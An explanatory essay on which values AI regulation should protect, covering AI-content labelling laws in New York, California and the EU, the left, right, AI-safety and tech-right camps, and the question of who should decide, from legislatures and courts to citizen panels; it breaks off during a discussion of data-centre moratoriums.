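# Whose values should AI regulation protect? Left, right and the search for shared policy

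## What does it mean for AI regulation to protect human values?

AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules on how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, people who agree on little else want more of it, including trade unionists, civil rights advocates, religious conservatives, populist Republican senators and some of the scientists who pioneered the technology. Some want to save jobs and secure equal treatment, some want to protect children and family life, and some fear that AI could kill everyone. Officials often call all these aims "human values", but the phrase combines two questions that need separate answers.

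One question is which values an AI system should follow. Researchers call the work of answering it alignment. Companies describe how their systems should behave in a document, which OpenAI calls a model specification and Anthropic calls a constitution, and then train the systems until their output fits it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) separate the normative part of this work, choosing the values, from the technical part, getting the system to act on them. They object that companies do much of the choosing themselves, often opaquely and with too little public scrutiny.

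The other question is what the law should protect from AI and from the people who deploy it. Here the duties fall on people and companies. Kolt and colleagues make the same distinction between legal alignment, which concerns the design of the system, and regulation, which concerns the conduct of those who produce, distribute and use it. A polite and truthful chatbot may still do harm by putting translators out of work, and a vicious one may hurt nobody if it never leaves the laboratory. The two questions can also overlap, since a legislature could order companies to train their systems in a particular way. But the dispute between left and right over AI law is mostly about what the law should protect.

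Writing "human values" into a law does not settle what protecting them means. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already asks that AI respect "human-centered values", including fairness and accountability. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that basic values often have no common measure, and concludes that no regulatory framework can escape this problem without assuming some contested order of priority. The paper argues against the idea that AI should copy whatever values people happen to hold, but the point also applies to statutes. A preamble can praise both fairness and liberty, but the drafters have to decide in the operative clauses which gives way when the two conflict.

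### Four choices inside one rule

Whoever drafts a rule on AI has to decide what counts as harm, whom the rule protects, who may enforce it, and what people must give up in exchange. None of these decisions is purely technical, even for a rule that looks almost neutral, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content. New York, California and the European Union have each written such a requirement, and the three versions differ on all four points.

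New York's version applies to advertising. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025, and it took effect in June 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires anyone who makes an advertisement for a product or service to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know is in it. The term covers a computer-made figure intended to pass for a human performer but not recognizable as any real performer.

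Supporters of the label law described the harm it prevents in different ways. Its biggest supporter, CT Mirror reported, was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In *Support S.8420-A (Gianaris)*, two of the union's officers, Damon and Bennett (2025), asked Hochul to sign the bill, citing fraud and arguing that viewers should be able to tell at once whether a performer is real. They did not mention jobs, but the city's labour federation did after the signing. NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office* credits the law and a companion bill on replicas of dead performers with helping to "mitigate performance replacement" as well as preventing deception.

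A clear label mostly fixes the harm of deception, but it does much less about displacement, because an advertiser who labels a commercial may still replace every actor in it. The actors gain only if viewers dislike the label enough that the advertiser goes back to hiring people.

California's legislators wrote AB 2839 to protect elections. *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025) describes the law as covering realistic fake audio or video that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. Legislators could point to real cases, such as the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which a voice resembling President Biden's told people not to vote. The law mainly banned these fakes, but satirists, and candidates who published fakes of themselves, could avoid the ban by adding a label.

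The European rule is wider than either. *Article 50* of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it, whatever the subject. The European Commission describes the risks as deception and manipulation, and the aim as the integrity of the information ecosystem, so the rule protects the public's shared information as much as any one viewer.

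Legislators' choices about whom to protect show up mostly in the exemptions. New York's law exempts audio advertisements, so it protects neither voice actors replaced by synthetic voices nor the listeners those voices fool. California's law protected candidates from damaging fakes but allowed flattering ones, which the court treated as viewpoint discrimination. European legislators require disclosure when AI generates text on a matter of public interest, but they trusted editors enough to exempt text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

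Enforcement differs just as much. In New York, the law firm Loeb & Loeb notes, the state enforces the law, with a civil penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Those are small sums for a national brand. California let any recipient of the offending content sue for damages, so a great many people could enforce its law, and in an election season a good number of them will be partisans of the other side. The court suggested that California could have limited the right to sue to candidates harmed by a false statement.

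Advertising agencies complained that New York's law would leave brands unsure how to comply, causing them expense and trouble. California's law burdened political speech, and humorists, including the conservative satire site the Babylon Bee, challenged it in court. Judge John Mendez ruled for them in August 2025. Because the law singled out speech by its content, he applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted the state's interest in honest elections but found that it had less restrictive options. It could have relied on defamation law, confined the ban to falsehoods about when and where to vote, or encouraged fact-checking. Satirists could avoid the ban by adding a disclaimer, but Mendez said this "would kill the joke", and the disclaimer would often have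 filled the whole screen.

Mendez also found the law too vague because its tests of harm "inherently rely on value judgments". For example, a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders will hurt the candidate with some voters and help them with others. The Washington Times (2026) reported that another federal judge struck down a similar law in Hawaii in January 2026.

European legislators considered the same burden on speech but kept the duty to disclose for satire and art, in a lighter form that must not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The European Commission's *Recital 134*, an official statement of the rule's purpose, presents this as compatible with freedom of expression. An American court might well disagree, because Mendez held that even a purely factual disclosure faces strict scrutiny when the speech is not commercial. New York's rule is easier to defend because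 it applies only to advertising.

### The parties

Four groups do most of the arguing over such choices in American politics.

Left-leaning critics want to restrain AI mainly to protect workers, equality, civil rights and democratic control of wealth. They include unions, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI at Google until 2020. Gage's *AI Factions* identifies a newer wing, the "AI populists", who care more about who holds power over AI than about what AI is.

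Right-leaning critics want to restrain AI mainly to protect family, faith, children, national community and an unaltered human nature. Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, is the most vocal of them, and Senator Josh Hawley is among their allies in Congress.

The AI safety camp consists of researchers and advocates who worry mainly that advanced AI could escape human control or cause mass harm. Many of them worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. The camp grew out of internet forums and a charitable movement called effective altruism. Its largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into the cause since 2016, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*.

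The tech right opposes all of these. It is made up of investors, executives and officials on the right who favour fast AI development with few rules. Leading examples are the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, whom Trump made AI and crypto "czar". They too argue on moral grounds, saying that delay means people die whom better medicine would have saved, and that heavy regulation gives power to governments and to the large companies that can afford to comply.

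Gage notes that the groups mean different things by "safety". The AI safety camp means preventing extinction, AI ethicists mean preventing bias and discrimination, and Trump's populist base means protecting children. The tech right takes the word to mean established firms using regulation to shut out competitors.

These labels are crude, and many people fit two of them. Justen, who works at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, says that people within each tribe vary widely. Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, and he is one of the best-known technology executives on the American right. Bannon worries about job losses, as unions do, though unions are split because the building trades want the construction work that data centres bring. Many in the AI safety camp now talk about unemployment, child safety and concentrated corporate power, so they can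 be hard to tell apart from left-leaning or right-leaning critics. But right-leaning critics strongly object to transhumanism, the view that humans may or should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. One of the safety camp's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started out in the 1990s on a mailing list devoted to it.

### From the open letters to autumn 2026

The public argument took its present form in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in the AI safety camp, published the letter that Musk signed, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. In May more than 350 executives and researchers, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, ranked the risk of extinction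 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Members of Congress introduced dozens of bills, but few became law. Both Republican and Democratic states moved faster. WashU Law's *Political Media* lists an Alabama law on deceptive election media that took effect in 2024, the year California passed its own.

Trump's return to office in 2025 gave the tech right influence in the White House, but that influence had limits. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Bannon and Hawley had opposed alongside Sanders and Warren. In December Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. This was another route to preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles signed by groups from left and right, followed in March 2026. Europe's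 labelling duties began to apply in August. By September, according to Gage's figures, the AI industry's political committees and nonprofits had raised more than $185 million for the 2026 elections and spent less than a third of it on candidates.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

The letters of 2023 also exposed a disagreement among people who all wanted AI restrained. The pause letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and within days the four disowned the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Both sides did agree on labelling,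 since the four endorsed the letter's proposal for watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

Their complaint is now called the distraction argument. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) describes it as the claim that a fixation on unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that already fall on marginalized people. Many in the AI safety camp reply that present harms are small compared with the end of humanity. The two sides disagree partly about how likely catastrophe is, which is a factual question. They also disagree about the first two of the drafter's choices, what counts as harm and whom to protect, and better forecasts would not settle that.

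One part of the distraction argument can be tested, and the evidence goes against it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, found in 2025 that people who encounter apocalyptic warnings about AI remain aware of its present dangers. Their finding is about public concern, so it doesn't settle whether one cause has drawn grants and legislators' time away from the other.

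Most research papers in AI ethics and AI safety don't engage with the other field, and very few are hostile to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly confrontational, while 59 tried to connect the two fields' concerns. The 95.4% figure probably overstates the divide, because a narrow technical paper with no reason to mention the other field scores the same as one that deliberately ignores it.

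The quarrel was partly political from the start. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, observed that the ethicists stressed harms to workers, racial minorities and the environment, which were familiar concerns of the left, while many on the catastrophe side were closer to tech libertarians or national security hawks. They thought the feud was weakening opposition to industry lobbyists. They pointed out that a manifesto popular in Silicon Valley listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". They also named measures that each camp could support for its own reasons, including independent audits, a public register of AI incidents and clear liability for developers. Their account describes Senate Republican leaders embracing laissez-faire but does not mention the religious and populist right. Less than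 a year later, Bannon and Hawley were fighting the tech right over state AI laws, raising concerns about children, family and faith that had not been central for either the ethicists or the catastrophe side.

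## Who should decide which values the law protects?

It would hardly matter who made the laws if somebody could prove whether protecting children or free speech matters more. The best-known argument that no such proof exists comes from Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin held that people face "choices between ends equally ultimate", and that realizing some means sacrificing others. He thought that putting all values on one scale treats a moral decision as a calculation that "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

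Berlin thought that other values could sometimes outweigh liberty, and that some choices between values are better than others. He pointed out that societies force children to go to school and forbid public executions. People accept these limits on freedom because they think ignorance and cruelty are worse. He also thought that two people's values can clash without either person being mistaken. His later essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal* imagines one person who always tells the truth and another who thinks the truth is sometimes too painful and destructive. They can look for common ground and still fail to find any.

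Spizzirri (2025) applies the argument to AI in *The Specification Trap*. He says that an instruction to be helpful and harmless only states a conflict, because the system still has to put one before the other in each case. Engineers can avoid converting every goal into a single score, but the system still has to choose an action, and that choice weighs the goals against each other.

Berlin's argument has a gap, because failing to settle a conflict between values does not show that nobody could ever settle it. A critic in the Mises Review, a libertarian review of books, raised this objection against the philosopher John Gray, who defends a similar view. The critic added that people can rank values without measuring them on a common scale, for instance by always putting liberty before equality. Both points are sound, but they do not help a legislator much, because even someone who found a correct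 ranking would still have to convince everyone else.

### From true morality to fair principles

That difficulty is central to Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asks which values AI systems should follow. He doubts that any existing moral theory is the whole truth, since each of the main Western ones either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much open. Even if one of them were true and its believers knew it, they could not persuade everyone with evidence and reason, because, as the philosopher John Rawls argued, reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live. Building AI on that theory would mean imposing it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could lead to domination. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people who disagree can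 accept as fair, rather than the true morality.

Gabriel borrows his methods from political theorists, who devised them for the state, so his argument applies to legislation with little change. One method is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for principles that people already endorse for different reasons, such as human rights. Another, Rawls's veil of ignorance, is to consider what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he expects that they would want humans to be able to control it and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. He also considers combining people's actual views through votes and debate.

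None of these methods is as neutral as it looks. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that the economist John Harsanyi, like Rawls, imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but reached a different result. If the choosers have an equal chance of being anyone and want the best outcome on average, they will pick the rule with the greatest total welfare, even if it leaves some people very badly off. So the outcome depends on how much risk the imagined choosers will take.

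*Position* raises a different worry, that a fair negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. It therefore proposes a fixed minimum standard for AI of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. That standard may suit a chatbot, but it would not settle which values a legislature should protect, because a law that puts free speech above child protection can meet it as easily as a law that does the reverse.

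People may also reject a fair rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that regulators should treat legitimacy as a separate goal from alignment, which is about whether a system pursues the right objectives. Legitimacy concerns who had the right to set those objectives, and he defines it as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. He notes that social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organize, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should make the rules.

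Abiri recommends that AI rules come from bodies the public already recognizes, that officials explain the rules in terms ordinary people can follow, and that those affected have a real chance to challenge them. These tests are useful for judging which of the bodies claiming authority over AI people will accept, but they don't measure how well those bodies decide.

### Elected legislatures

Legislatures have the simplest claim to decide, since voters choose and can remove their members. Gabriel adds that majority voting lets more people live under rules they have endorsed and counts each person once. A vote also shows that people have accepted a principle, while a philosophical argument shows only that they have reason to accept it. In the United States, there is first a dispute over which legislature should decide, because the federal government is trying to override the states.

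One objection is that a majority may have no consistent will to express. Suppose a bill on chatbots has to state whether child protection (C), anti-discrimination (D) or free speech (F) comes first when they conflict. The legislature has three equal blocs, which rank the values C-D-F, D-F-C and F-C-D.

The first and third blocs prefer C to D, the first and second prefer D to F, and the second and third prefer F to C, each by two to one. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, in which each value loses to one of the others. If the legislature votes on two values first and then sets the winner against the remaining one, the order of the votes determines which value wins.

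| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Value that comes first in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against D | C | C against F | F |
| D against F | D | D against C | C |
| F against C | F | F against D | D |

The value left out of the first vote always wins. A committee chair who cares most about child protection (C) would therefore schedule D against F first, and C would win even though two thirds of the members prefer F to C.

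The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can always give a consistent group ranking and also meet three mild conditions. The method must follow any unanimous preference, compare two options only by how the voters rank those two, and not make one voter a dictator.

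Whoever sets the agenda decides which values are considered. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes diversity in an AI system's outputs from shared authority over how to frame the problem, which categories to use and how to combine people's views. Somebody has already left jobs and family life out of the chatbot bill, so the main concerns of a union or a church may have been excluded before the first vote.

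Defenders of legislatures have two good replies. The first is that cycles arise only under particular patterns of disagreement. If no bloc in the example ranked free speech last, for instance, the majority's preferences would form a consistent order. The second is that courts with several judges, regulatory commissions and citizens' panels also vote, so they can run into the same cycle. Arrow's theorem is a reason to make the agenda public and let a later majority reopen the question, but not to hand the question to somebody else.

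### Courts applying constitutional rights

A majority can be unjust even when its will is consistent. Neuman observes that strong public support would not make a discriminatory policy just. The case for courts is that they can protect people whom the majority has outvoted. A single person can bring a complaint, the judge has to give reasons, and the loser can usually appeal, so courts do well on Abiri's test of whether people have a real chance to challenge a rule. The few satirists who challenged California's ban on election deepfakes needed to persuade only one judge, whereas legislators would probably never have repealed the ban to please them.

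Judges enforce a ranking of values that nobody chose with AI in mind. The American constitution gives speech very strong protection and has no comparable clause on a child's development or a worker's job. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms, but not its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned in training. They add that government limits on releasing a model openly would be a prior restraint, a bar on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Courts could therefore strike down some of the AI safety camp's central proposals even if Congress supports them.

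A focus on rights can also direct attention to the wrong thing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that democracies look mainly at the policy built into an AI system, and less at whether the system violates somebody's rights. One of its examples is a program that predicts who will make a good teacher. Its designers may set it to avoid recommending bad teachers, even if it then overlooks more good ones. That setting affects every applicant and every school, but no applicant has a right to a different one.

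Supporters of judicial review answer that judges mostly rule options out and leave politicians to choose among the rest. Judge Mendez, for example, listed several narrower ways for California to protect its elections. This description is fair, but when the constitution rules out most of the options one side favors, the judge in effect decides which side prevails.

### Expert regulators

Few legislators or judges could say how accurate a medical AI should be, or how to test it. They can pass such questions to specialists, who can also revise their answers more quickly than a parliament can amend a statute. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, but in May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. A company that follows their standards will be legally presumed to have met the requirements. However,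 the two organizations missed their deadline of August 2025.

Specialists also make value choices, which their technical vocabulary can hide. An engineer can define fairness as equal error rates for different groups, or as scores that mean the same thing for every group. Neuman points out that a system cannot always satisfy both definitions. A committee that picks one of them for a standard takes a position on what people owe each other, and few voters will hear about it.

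Administrative law offers a partial remedy. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version, and courts can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. Abiri treats these duties as the main source of an agency's legitimacy, and warns that agencies undermine it when they hand decisions to software that nobody can explain. The duties work best when elected politicians have already settled the conflict of values and left specialists to measure and test. If legislators require only that AI be "fair", they leave that conflict to the regulator.

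### AI companies

Companies already write the rules that most people encounter when they use AI. They know their systems best and can correct a rule within weeks. Speed matters because what a rule means in practice can change. In Spizzirri's example about consent, a designer tells an assistant to get the user's approval before acting, but users grow so attached to the assistant that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still follows the rule, but the rule no longer protects the user's independence. Spizzirri objects mainly to rules that nobody updates, and companies can update theirs faster than anyone else.

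But nobody outside the companies gave them this authority. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions and publishes reasons, much as a court does. Abiri accepts that such a board can make the company's decisions less arbitrary, but argues that it cannot justify Meta's having so much power over public speech. He makes the same point about the constitutions that AI companies write for their models.

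A company could reply that its customers can leave, while citizens cannot opt out of government rules. People on the left who dislike President Trump's order against "woke AI" have some reason to take that argument seriously. But competition gives a choice only to the customer. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software, or a parent whose child's school has adopted a chatbot, did not choose the product and cannot switch to another.

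### Panels of citizens

A panel of ordinary people has no shareholders and does not need campaign money. If the organizers choose members at random and give them time and balanced information, the panel can show what the public would think after studying the question. Abiri suggests using such panels to help write "public constitutions" for AI. A recognized public body would adopt these constitutions, publish them with reasons and renew them.

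AI companies have tried simpler versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote. The organizers kept the statements that had support across the groups and trained a model on them. Participants disagreed on the question closest to the dispute between left and right. Some wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, others wanted the opposite, and the final text included neither principle.

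In 2025, OpenAI ran a separate survey of more than 1,000 people from many countries. It asked them to rank several possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their choices. It then had a model rank the same answers according to OpenAI's specification. The two sets of rankings mostly matched. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the specification and kept others, including the limits on tailored political content, which some participants wanted to relax.

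The result suggests that OpenAI's rules are not far from what these participants wanted, but it gives them no authority over the rules. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the document under review and made the final decisions. Abiri counts a panel as public authorship only if it has credible representation, open proceedings, and an institution with a duty either to adopt its proposals or to justify departing from them. OpenAI explained some of its refusals but had no duty to do so.

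A weakness of even a well-run panel is that voters didn't elect its members and can't remove them. Farrell and Han (2025) warn more generally, in *AI and Democratic Publics*, that schemes for improving democracy with AI make strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. Using a survey of rankings, for instance, means assuming that people already have settled views and that the task is to add them up. Panels are easier to defend as advisers. A legislature could ask a panel how to order C, D and F and publish the answer. It would then have to explain to voters why it followed or ignored the advice.

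### Moral and religious traditions

Every claimant so far offers a procedure, but a religious believer may think that procedures such as voting don't address what people ought to want, only what they do want. Gabriel acknowledges that much of humanity would look first to religion for the values to put into AI, though he leaves it out of his own list of candidates.

Berlin, who opposed theocracy, offers perhaps the best argument for taking traditions into account. When people decide how much liberty to give up for some other good, he wrote, they rely on a vision of "what constitutes a fulfilled human life". If so, a secular official who weighs free speech against child protection relies on such a vision as much as a bishop does, though less openly.

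Gabriel's objection to any single moral doctrine also applies to basing law on one tradition. In a large country, most citizens fall outside any given tradition, and a law that rests only on that tradition's authority gives them no reason to obey except force. Members of a tradition also disagree about what it requires. Berlin himself distrusted people who would force society into a pattern, whether they took it from an imaginary past or an imaginary future.

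Believers can reply that they do not need to rule to be heard. They can argue and vote like everyone else, and their traditions often support rules that outsiders also accept. Gabriel notes that people have defended human rights by drawing on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

But a shared moral vocabulary is a poor guide to policy. *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (Blaszczyk, 2025) observes that Trump's executive order of January 2025 made "human flourishing" a goal of American AI policy while cutting regulation. The phrase has a long history in religious and classical ethics, and AI ethicists use it to argue for more regulation. Blaszczyk concludes that anyone can bend humanist language to their own ends, and gives examples from AI companies, the film industry and politicians.

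### Charter rights and core socialist values

Some governments name the values their AI laws protect. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the amended text. Article 1 lists a better-functioning internal market as the Act's first purpose. It then calls for strong protection of health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, including democracy, the rule of law and care for the environment.

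The Charter is the EU's bill of rights. It covers all three values from the voting example, which are free expression, non-discrimination and the protection of children, but sets no general order among them. Politicians passed the Act, standards bodies are filling in the details, and judges will decide many of the conflicts. The Court of Justice can also strike down EU legislation that violates the Charter.

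Pavlidis (2026) argues that the Act makes fundamental rights part of companies' legal obligations throughout the life of an AI system. The definition of a "serious incident", for example, covers deaths, damage to infrastructure and breaches of duties meant to protect fundamental rights. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which include some of the gravest uses of AI. Blaszczyk also reports the criticism that the people meant to oversee AI systems may end up approving decisions they cannot evaluate.

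The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires those who provide or use such services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve official values promoted by the Communist Party, including freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, along with patriotism and harmony. The same article, Article 4, prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. It also requires measures against discrimination by race, faith, sex and other traits. Article 10 requires providers to keep minors from becoming addicted to their services.

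The Chinese and EU lists of values overlap more than a reader might expect. The larger difference is in who decides what the words mean. Seven Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures*, and government departments inspect services and impose penalties. A service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Users may complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, but no Chinese court can strike down the rules for violating the constitution. The laws also differ in scope, since the EU's Act deals mainly with what AI does to people, while Article 4 of the *Interim Measures* specifies which values companies' AI output must respect. The *Interim Measures* thus apply one official doctrine to both AI alignment and regulation. This is close to the domination that Gabriel feared.

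Chinese citizens may see such rules as legitimate. Abiri cites survey research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that Chinese respondents considered a policy, even online censorship, more legitimate when the government put it into legal form, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts. Public acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a government has chosen its values fairly. But respondents gave legal form less weight than signs of fair procedure, such as having a chance to be heard and being treated neutrally and respectfully.

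## What do left-leaning critics want AI regulation to protect?

No official text in the United States ranks the values that AI law should serve, so each camp writes its own list. One of the most detailed on the left comes from the AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions representing nearly 15 million workers. In March 2026 its Tech Institute attached a supplemental statement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes replacing people in most jobs and calls for the benefits of AI to be shared. The institute supported "the spirit" of the Declaration, but its statement also covers unions, copyright and discrimination, which none of the Declaration's 33 principles mentions.

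The institute called work "an essential element of human dignity" and said it had to be central to any debate about AI policy. It rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and it wanted workers to help decide when and how companies develop and use the technology. It then listed eight policies, and the AFL-CIO had already given its reasons for them in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of principles from the previous October.

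| Policy in the statement | What the AFL-CIO wants in practice |
|---|---|
| Labour rights and collective bargaining | Employers negotiate with unions over new technology, and workers who lose their jobs get notice, income support and retraining |
| Limits on harmful uses at work | Workers know what data employers collect and have to opt in, a human reviews automated decisions, and workers can appeal |
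| Copyright | Developers train AI on creative work only with consent and payment |
| Training | Apprenticeships and joint programmes of unions and employers replace quick courses |
| Worker voice in research | Unions take part in AI research that taxpayers fund |
| Transparency and accountability | Workers get plain explanations and may override AI on professional grounds, and companies pay large penalties for harm |
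| Government purchasing | Agencies negotiate with their staff before adopting AI that affects them |
| Civil rights and democracy | The law bars systems that exclude people by race, gender, age or disability, and punishes the use of AI to undermine elections |

Most of these policies give workers a say in decisions without dictating the outcome. A union could use them to block a system, or to accept it in return for higher pay. The federation points out that unions have bargained over new technology for more than a century. It fears that AI will weaken their ability to bargain, because surveillance systems can alert a manager when somebody says the word "union", and employers can manipulate schedules to stop people from organizing.

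Bernie Sanders's case for regulating AI starts with wages. According to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026), he is set to chair the Senate's labour committee again in January 2027, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), his staff calculated that productivity has risen by 150% since 1973 and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. The pay figure covers only non-managers and leaves out benefits such as health insurance, so it makes the gap look wider than it is. The staff infer that owners will keep the gains from AI too unless the law changes. They have some good evidence of what the companies intend. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told investors that its product meant "no workers compensation",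 and its competitor Kodiak presented rising driver wages as "the problem".

The staff's best-known estimate, that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million jobs within ten years, is much weaker. They produced it by asking ChatGPT to read the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks the technology could perform. The total includes 61% of janitors and 40% of registered nurses. The staff admit that nobody knows what will happen and call the result one potential future. Even a correct list of tasks that a machine could do would not show how many workers will be laid off, since employers also have to consider the machine's price and what customers will accept.

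Sanders proposes a 32-hour week at full pay, a "robot tax" on large corporations, and rules giving workers at least 20% of the stock and 45% of the board seats at large companies. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), published in The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposes a mass employment programme funded by a tax on AI. Cheques funded by such a tax could replace lost income, but if work is essential to dignity, as the AFL-CIO holds, laid-off workers also need new jobs. Casar's programme would provide them, and a shorter week could spread the remaining work among more people.

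### Equal treatment and privacy

Left-leaning critics have the same worry about power outside the workplace. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry, argues that powerful people and organizations mostly use AI on everyone else, for example to decide who gets a loan or a job. Applicants often don't know that a system has judged them, and they can't find out how it did so or appeal. The report adds that a computer's score can make unequal treatment look deserved. This reasoning underlies laws against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system causes unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for a legally protected group.

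These critics value privacy for a similar reason. Information about people gives power to whoever holds it, and they worry about the state as well as companies. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez complained that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, works with AI companies to surveil Americans (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Brennan and colleagues also single out immigration enforcement, saying officials there routinely broke legal norms even before they had AI.

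The usual legal remedy is consent, but an employee who needs the job will rarely refuse to be monitored, and a person facing deportation has no chance to refuse. Consent therefore protects workers best when a union negotiates the terms, and it hardly restrains the police. Limiting the government requires rules on what agencies may collect, and the AFL-CIO says less about such rules than about employers.

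### Who should own AI?

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argued that the public should share in the wealth from AI because it rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what tens of millions of people have created. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, which would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

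The bill would also give the public a say in company decisions. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions they thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, which a tax on profits alone would not allow.

His argument from collective knowledge supports some public claim on AI profits, but not specifically a half share. It is also hard to reconcile with the AFL-CIO's position on copyright. Treating training data as a common inheritance implies that the returns should go to everybody, whereas copyright implies that developers owe the money to the writers and musicians who own the work. A law could provide for both, though each payment would leave less for the other.

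Another objection comes from critics who share Sanders's goals. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that a government with a stake in AI profits would have reason to remove regulations and let companies exploit workers and users. The commissioners' duty to the public only partly answers this objection, because voters who receive a yearly cheque from AI companies may also want those companies to earn more, and those voters elect the politicians who choose the commissioners.

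### Data centres, climate and construction jobs

The left's most ambitious proposal on the environment is a moratorium on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In webinar slides, the AI Now Institute (2026) says data centres use scarce water and land, pollute the air, raise electricity bills and keep coal and gas plants running. In 2025, Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, became the first national organization to call for a total moratorium, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide*.

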